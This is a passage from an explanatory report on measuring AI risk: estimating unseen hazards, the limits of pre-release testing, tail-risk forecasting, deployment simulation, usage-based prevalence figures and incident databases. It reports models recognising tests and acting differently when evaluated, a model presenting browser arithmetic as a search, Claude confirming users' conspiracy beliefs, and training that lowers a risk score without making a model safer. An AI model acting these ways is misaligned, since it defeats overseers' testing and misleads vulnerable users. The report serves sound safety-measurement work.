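Two competent teams may therefore produce different lists, and they may not even agree on what counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model with a badly specified goal. Safety researchers widely accept this as a hazard, but it is unclear whether it counts by itself or only if the model is also superintelligent and scheming. Wisakanto and colleagues hope the records from their workbook will allow future studies of coverage and consistency.

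### Estimating how many hazards both teams missed

Differences between teams give a rough indication of how much remains to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a program.

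Suppose two teams search for hazards in the same model without consulting each other. Team A finds 40 and team B finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. Team B has found half of team A's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards there are, its 30 imply a total of 60. As a formula,

N = n₁n₂ ÷ m = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found, and m is the number found by both. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so an estimated 10 remain unseen. With such small numbers, chance alone gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 50 to 70 for the total, or between zero and 20 unseen hazards.

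The formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, some are obvious to everyone and others are hard for everyone, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a model has 100 hazards, and each of two teams has an 80 per cent chance of finding any one of the 40 easy hazards but only a 10 per cent chance for each of the 60 hard ones. On average, each team finds 38 hazards, with about 26 in common. Together they find about 50 and miss about 50, nearly all of them hard to find. The formula gives a total of about 55, which implies that only about five are missing.

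The teams also need to work independently. If both use the same taxonomy or ask the same language model for ideas, their lists will overlap more and the estimated total will fall. Using two different language models may not solve this, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. The estimate will rise if one team specialises in cybersecurity and the other in biology, because their lists will have few hazards in common however thoroughly they search. It will also rise if the teams describe the same hazard in different words and nobody notices. In the first example, recognising only 15 of the 20 matches would raise the estimate from 60 to 80.

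Even an accurate count of the unseen hazards would not measure their risk, because one of them could be more dangerous than all the others together. Capture–recapture therefore cannot supply the upper bound on risk that a list of scenarios lacks. It is more useful for showing that a search is unfinished. If two teams with similar expertise found 40 and 30 hazards but had only five in common, the estimated total would be 240. The teams would have found 65 of these, so the developer would have no good reason to stop looking.

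## Can tests before release predict rare failures at deployment scale?

A developer who has found a hazard still needs to know how often the model will cause harm that way. The developer can run the model many times before release and count the failures, but this can miss rare failures that will still happen every day after release. A test might use thousands or millions of conversations, while users of a popular model have about a billion a day.

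### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails in each conversation with probability p, and testers run n independent conversations drawn from the same mix as real use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

| Conversations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion conversations |
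|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 million |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test cannot show this. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n. To show that a model with a billion conversations a day causes at most one harmful event a year, testers would need about 1.1 trillion conversations without a harmful event, as many as users have in three years.

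Engineers met this problem in aircraft software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure on a single computer, or 114 years with 10,000 computers.

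Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive input in service but that testers can run quickly. If the same program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. However, testers must also judge whether each answer is acceptable, which can take longer than generating it. If an automated grader wrongly flagged one conversation in a million, three billion conversations would produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check.

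Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without a failure. By the same formula, a model that has completed a million test conversations without a failure has about a 0.1 per cent chance of completing the next billion without one.

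Rare failures can remain after developers fix the ones that testers find. The faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first, so later ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault. If a developer retrains a model after a failed test, earlier conversations without failures are only indirect evidence about the new model, because they came from the old one.

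### Counting other evidence of safety

An assessor may have good reasons to trust a system before testing it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used conservative Bayesian inference to include such reasons in the assessment of self-driving cars, which would otherwise need an infeasible number of test miles on the road. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, but the conservative version requires only a limited statement, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹", and assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits it.

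Suppose an assessor who makes that statement wants to show that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁶. In the least favourable case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above 10⁻⁶. About 750,000 clean trials would then raise the assessor's confidence from 90 to 95 per cent. Without the initial statement, the assessor would need about three million clean trials under the 3/n rule.

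The saving depends on the initial 90 per cent being justified, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. A developer's record provides little. If a method has produced five successful products out of five, and the observer knows nothing else, their formula gives the next one a (5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) ≈ 86 per cent chance of success. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody has shown that the old ones met the target. For language models, showing that is the original problem.

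*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) formalises the common practice of running a system on a small scale first and using the accident-free period to justify confidence in the next stage. The Utah acne pilot similarly relaxes physician review in stages. This approach would help much less with a chatbot that went straight from a million test conversations to a billion a day.

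### Forecasting from near misses

A test that only counts failures doesn't measure how close the model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and give a dangerous answer to the same request another time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

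In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They use each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. A developer can estimate p by sampling many answers. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, the developer can instead calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. Even if every sampled answer is harmless, this calculation can show that p is 10⁻⁶ for one query and 10⁻⁴ for another.

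Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

| Measure | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest pᵢ | How often the most effective query works |
| Behaviour frequency | The fraction of queries with pᵢ above a threshold τ | How common it is for a query to work routinely |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) | The chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once |

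Aggregate risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to cause a failure. If 100,000 independent queries each have a 10⁻⁵ probability of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a large deployment will probably include some that are more dangerous than any in the test. To forecast these, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score:

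ψ = −log(−log p)

Using natural logarithms, p = 10⁻⁶ gives a score of −2.6, p = 10⁻⁴ gives −2.2, and p = 0.5 gives 0.4. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of S is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

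The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If Q is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S(Q) = 1/n, and

log(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this last step with −b instead of +b, apparently by mistake. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the version above in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

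Converting Q back to a probability gives −log p = e^(−Q), which is proportional to n^(1/a). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Worst query's p | Source |
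|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 0.065 | Forecast |

The test would probably have produced no failures, yet the forecast is that one query among 100,000 will produce a failure about once in 60 attempts.

The forecast in this example also depends heavily on a few measurements. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had p = 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the exponent would shrink by only a sixth each time, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 0.0003, fifty times lower. Fitting the line to ten scores rather than two reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts remain sensitive to which queries are in the test.

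### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to obtain the information. The researchers measured the elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast worst-query risk for up to 90,000 other queries, and tests of 1,000 to forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000. They compared these forecasts with the measured probabilities. For aggregate risk, they simulated the deployments by drawing repeatedly from the same pool of queries.

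They also compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so relies mostly on ordinary queries. A log error of 1 in the table means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Result for misuse | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: mean log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
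| Behaviour frequency: mean log error | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries: mean log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts that were too low matter most because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line method produced fewer of these underestimates, and they tended to be smaller.

Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all sizes of test and deployment, 72 per cent of the forecasts of worst-query risk were that close. The mean log error was 1.7, which corresponds to a factor of 50. If that mean and the 72 per cent describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

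The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability of the worst answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would do as an agent.

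Deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. A billion conversations a day is a million times the size of a test of 1,000, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

More fundamentally, the method requires test queries from the same distribution as the real ones, but that distribution changes as attackers adapt and customers find new uses. The developer must also name the behaviour in advance and have a way to score it. Forecasts for 19 substances therefore give no information about a twentieth, or about a kind of harm that nobody has considered.

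### When the test lacks a rare kind of prompt

A test can be unrepresentative even if its prompts come from the right distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

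They trace such errors to chance variation in the test, to curvature in a line that should be straight, and to rare kinds of prompt that the test misses by chance. In one of their experiments, 0.32 per cent of prompts used an unusually effective attack. At that rate, a random test of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of including no such prompts, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 per cent chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, the line describes only ordinary prompts. If a model's responses to ordinary prompts are a poor guide to its responses to the rare kind, no forecasting method can make up for the missing data.

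Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. Training it to be predictable reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leak far less likely. A gentler version of the training reduced the error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2.

The training needs safeguards, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a trial without the usual protection, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, and they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

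### Making rare failures easier to observe

Testers can also estimate a small probability by causing the failure more often and correcting for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues first create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it:

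estimated p = (1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ) ÷ Q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, P(xᵢ) and Q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give answer xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to give each of those. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000 = 10⁻⁴. At that rate, testers who sampled 500 answers from the original model would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones.

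In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to real use. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers of commercial models lack. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous. That concern is greatest for agents, as the AISI incident showed.

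*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures using only a model's answers to prompts. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, searches for similar prompts with even worse results, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and half the prompts left after three rounds cause the failure, the estimated probability that a random prompt causes it is 0.1³ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴.

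This method used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of extremely long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are artificial strings of words chosen with the help of another language model, and changing that model changes the probabilities. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often failures will happen in use.

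### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests representative by basing them on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. An automated grader then counts the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using tools. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations to check the forecasts.

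OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI fixed the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although it had improved the method after the model's release. When the rate of a kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously caused trouble, were right 54 per cent of the time.

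A simpler forecast is that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but not on average. Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to remove.

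The 3/n rule also limits tests that replay conversations. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, so such behaviour could still occur up to 12,500 times a day. For kinds of misbehaviour not listed in advance, the detection limit was roughly 0.003 per cent with about 700,000 replies. This is about seven times 3/n, mainly because the researchers assumed that a new problem would have to occur ten times before their audit reliably detected it.

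The main study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so it missed many of the deployments an assessor would want to include in a total. Outsiders cannot use OpenAI's private records, but WildChat is a rough substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

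### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. This assumption may not hold for language models, which can often tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of conventional tests as tests, but mislabelled only 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests. Clues that a record came from a test included exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py".

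This experiment shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it always considers the question or acts on the answer. Without being asked, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that someone was evaluating its alignment in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Graders judged that such reasoning affected its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

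Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the conversations it classifies as real, never misbehaves in those it classifies as tests, and classifies 99 per cent of tests correctly. It will fail in only 0.01 per cent of tests, so 500 tests have a 95 per cent chance of producing no failures. The 3/n rule would then give an upper bound of 0.6 per cent, below the true rate. Running 100,000 more tests of the same kind would give a fairly precise estimate of 0.01 per cent, about a hundred times too low.

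Models are much less likely to recognise a test when it replays real conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. Agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files and websites that change, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the responses of an agent's tools. At first, a model comparing a real record with a simulated one mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, almost chance, once the simulating model had the original record, the relevant code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

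Realistic replays still come from conversations people had with an older model. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the forecasts would remain accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new ability led customers to use the model in a new way, OpenAI would have no earlier conversations of that kind to replay.

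## What do usage records and incident reports measure after release?

After releasing a model, a developer can count problems in real conversations instead of forecasting them. Drug regulators similarly monitor medicines after approval, because a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000 people but may become obvious once millions take the drug. The usual measure for AI is prevalence, the share of users or conversations that show a particular problem in a given period.

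### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI defined three problems, consulted clinicians on the definitions, and estimated the share of weekly users who showed signs of each. The table multiplies those shares by 800 million weekly users, the same calculation that the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* makes for the first two rows.

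| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. The message figure for suicide also uses a broader definition than the user figure, because it includes implicit signs.

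A weekly share does not show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI would have to follow users over time to find where in this range the figure falls.

Rare problems are also hard to count accurately. If p is the true share of users with a problem, s the share of them that a classifier detects, and f the share of other users that it flags by mistake, then

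flagged share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose 0.07 per cent of users are true cases, and the classifier detects 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of other users. It will flag about 0.16 per cent of all users, more than twice the true share, and three in five of those flagged will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, but it does not give the classifier's detection rate or false-positive rate in its announcement.

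Later figures are scarce. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figures. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Google had not released comparable data on suicide and self-harm for its Gemini chatbot.

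### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It examined both what the AI did and the state of the user. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to believe false things, hand their moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

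A smaller model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from "none" to "severe". It rated the potential to distort the user's view of reality as severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In one pattern, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that family members or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 rated severe.

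The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had affected users. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, users had typically sent a message that Claude had drafted, or taken another step it suggested, and regretted it.

These figures are closer to a harm rate than OpenAI's, but they are less exact than they look. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.048 per cent figure runs from 0.045 to 0.052, but it accounts only for chance variation in the sample. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe", although the 0.076 per cent figure depends on telling them apart. Sharma and colleagues say that their method does not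 give high-precision estimates.

The rates also vary by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. An assessor should therefore not apply Claude's average to a companion app or a coding assistant.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over that period, but they could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer that relied on complaints would miss many of them.

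### A hazard that entered the tests late

OpenAI already tested how its models handled suicide and self-harm before release. It added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests only in October 2025, almost three years after launching ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well.

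Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, had raised the hazard in a 2023 journal article, asking whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. But usage records showed how common such signs were only after hundreds of millions of people were using the product. The records also let OpenAI check its fixes. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 per cent in real use.

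### From a flagged conversation to a harm

Some of the 560,000 people would have had symptoms without ChatGPT, and some may use chatbots more because they are ill, so the figure is not a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. Sarma, a psychiatrist quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. To estimate the harm that ChatGPT adds, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who do not use chatbots.

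They would also need to know how often the model responds badly. OpenAI's 65 per cent reduction could be a fall from 20 per cent of responses to 7 per cent, or from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent, and the announcement does not give the rates. The standard for a bad response is also uncertain, since the clinicians who judged the responses agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Medical records provide evidence from outside the companies. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre for words related to AI. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

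Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but the two could be close by coincidence. Their figure is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of ChatGPT users or messages in a week.

Clinicians' notes also omit cases that nobody asked about. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes a Danish study in which researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Notes of potentially harmful chatbot use became more frequent. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard, who worked on the study, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff and thinks many more cases went undetected.

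Harm that develops slowly is even harder to detect. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and others who lose sleep or withdraw from people although no message is overtly unsafe. Sharma and colleagues graded each conversation separately, so they could not see this kind of drift. They also could not detect harm to a user who followed bad advice and never mentioned it to Claude again. They therefore think their rates of actual distortion are probably lower bounds, although false alarms by the classifier would inflate the rates.

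The OpenAI and Anthropic figures also cover only the companies' own chat services. There is no central record of how people use downloaded models, so nobody can produce an equivalent figure for them.

### Why incident counts are not rates

Incident databases cover many developers. The two best known, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), rely mainly on news reports. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports that the OECD monitor's count rose from about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024.

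That is a 42-fold increase, but it does not show that AI became 42 times more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count mixes three quantities, which can be written as

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

If use grew 21-fold and journalists became twice as likely to report each incident, the number of reported incidents would rise 42-fold even if the harm per use stayed the same.

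Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for conversations in which a chatbot encourages an American user's suicidal thoughts or fails to discourage them. They searched the OECD monitor and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained, compared with one in 2024.

They then estimated the true numbers from OpenAI's 0.15 per cent, figures on web traffic, and test results for different versions of ChatGPT:

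| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses rose by two-thirds. The estimated levels are probably too high, because the test results came from deliberately difficult conversations. The trend is also uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their inputs, they found only a 59 per cent probability that exposure was growing while harm per conversation was falling.

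Another way to allow for exposure is to divide incidents by a general measure of AI use. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, found that entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while companies' spending on access to advanced models grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar therefore fell by 91 per cent. But they found that OpenAI's content moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

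Trout and colleagues conclude that use is growing much faster than incidents, and they tested this by leaving out different data series. They suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents, as AI failures become too routine to make the news. That would lower the ratio of incidents to use even if AI were no safer. Counts of moderation actions have a different bias, because a company that looks harder for violations finds more of them.

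Incident reports are also a skewed sample. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that alarming events with legal consequences are reported, while gradual emotional dependence seldom is.

These biases carry over into any probability calculated from the reports. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) proposes building risk models from news stories about AI incidents. If 40 of 100 stories about recruitment software involved discrimination, an assessor could not say how often the software discriminates without knowing how many applicants it assessed.

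Developers could calculate better failure rates, since they have records of both failures and total use for the services they run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that outsiders cannot analyse incident reports that developers keep private. Regulators are beginning to see some of these records because of legal duties to report serious incidents.

### Estimating how many future reports will be of new kinds

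Even without exposure data, a database can give some indication of how incomplete a list of hazards is. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, uses the kinds of event that have appeared exactly once. If N is the number of reports and n₁ is the number that are each the only one of their kind,

chance that the next report is of a new kind ≈ n₁ ÷ N

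If an assessor sorts 200 reports and finds that 30 are each the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next report will be of a new kind is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 per cent. A report picked at random from the 200 and treated as the latest arrival has a 15 per cent chance of being one of those 30, and so of a kind absent from the other 199. The next real report should have about the same chance of being of a new kind.

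About 15 of the next 100 reports should therefore be of kinds not seen in the first 200, though some of those 15 may be of the same new kind. If 20 other kinds had appeared exactly twice, chance alone would give this 15 per cent estimate a 95 per cent range of about 7 to 23 per cent.

Capture–recapture estimates how many hazards remain unseen. Good–Turing estimates how often those unseen hazards will appear in reports, which is closer to what an assessor wants to know, but neither method measures severity.

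The estimate assumes that future reports will come from the same mix of events, with each kind as likely to be reported as before. This is doubtful for AI because new models create new kinds of failure, and a famous case can prompt reporters to look for more like it. The mix also depends on who contributes. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a single prolific person often submits many of the reports on one incident. Cebrian and colleagues found in simulations that a regulator's choice of which reports to handle can encourage some kinds of reporting and discourage others.

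Duplicate reports distort the result even if reporting is stable. Suppose ten kinds in the example appear twice only because two newspapers covered the same event. Removing the ten duplicates leaves 190 reports, of which 40 are the only one of their kind, and the estimate rises from 15 to 21 per cent.

The assessor also needs a fixed way to sort reports into kinds. "Bad medical advice" could be one kind or be split into wrong doses, missed allergies and false reassurance. The estimate would be 30 per cent if finer sorting produced 60 kinds with only one report each, but 3 per cent if coarser sorting produced six such kinds. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that different people classify the same incidents and harms differently. Two assessors could therefore get very different estimates from the same database.

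An assessor could reduce this problem by fixing the categories in advance and having two people sort the reports independently. A high estimate would then be a good reason to keep looking for hazards, but a low one would be much weaker evidence that the list is nearly complete, because the calculation omits unreported harms.

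## Can harm be estimated scenario by scenario?

Usage records show how often something looks wrong in a conversation, but not how much harm the AI added. They show even less about deliberate misuse, because the damage happens elsewhere, for example in a hospital's computers, and criminals would have attacked some of the victims anyway. Some researchers therefore choose a few representative attack scenarios and estimate how much harm each causes without AI and how much it causes when the attackers have AI. The increase is the AI's uplift.

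The most detailed version of this approach comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray and colleagues set it out in six steps in December 2025.

### From a scenario to a sum of money

The assessor first chooses scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues use lists that give 560 combinations. They drop unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to help. They accept that this may miss entirely new kinds of attack, but expect those to be a small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

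The assessor then breaks each scenario into the four parameters used in the earlier example of criminal groups: actors, attempts, chance of success and damage. The assessor usually splits the chance of success further, into stages such as getting into a network and stealing the data. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but a list of stages can leave out routes that the experts would have allowed for if they had judged the attack as a whole.

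The assessor then sets a baseline by estimating every parameter for a world without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies. The table shows an invented example.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
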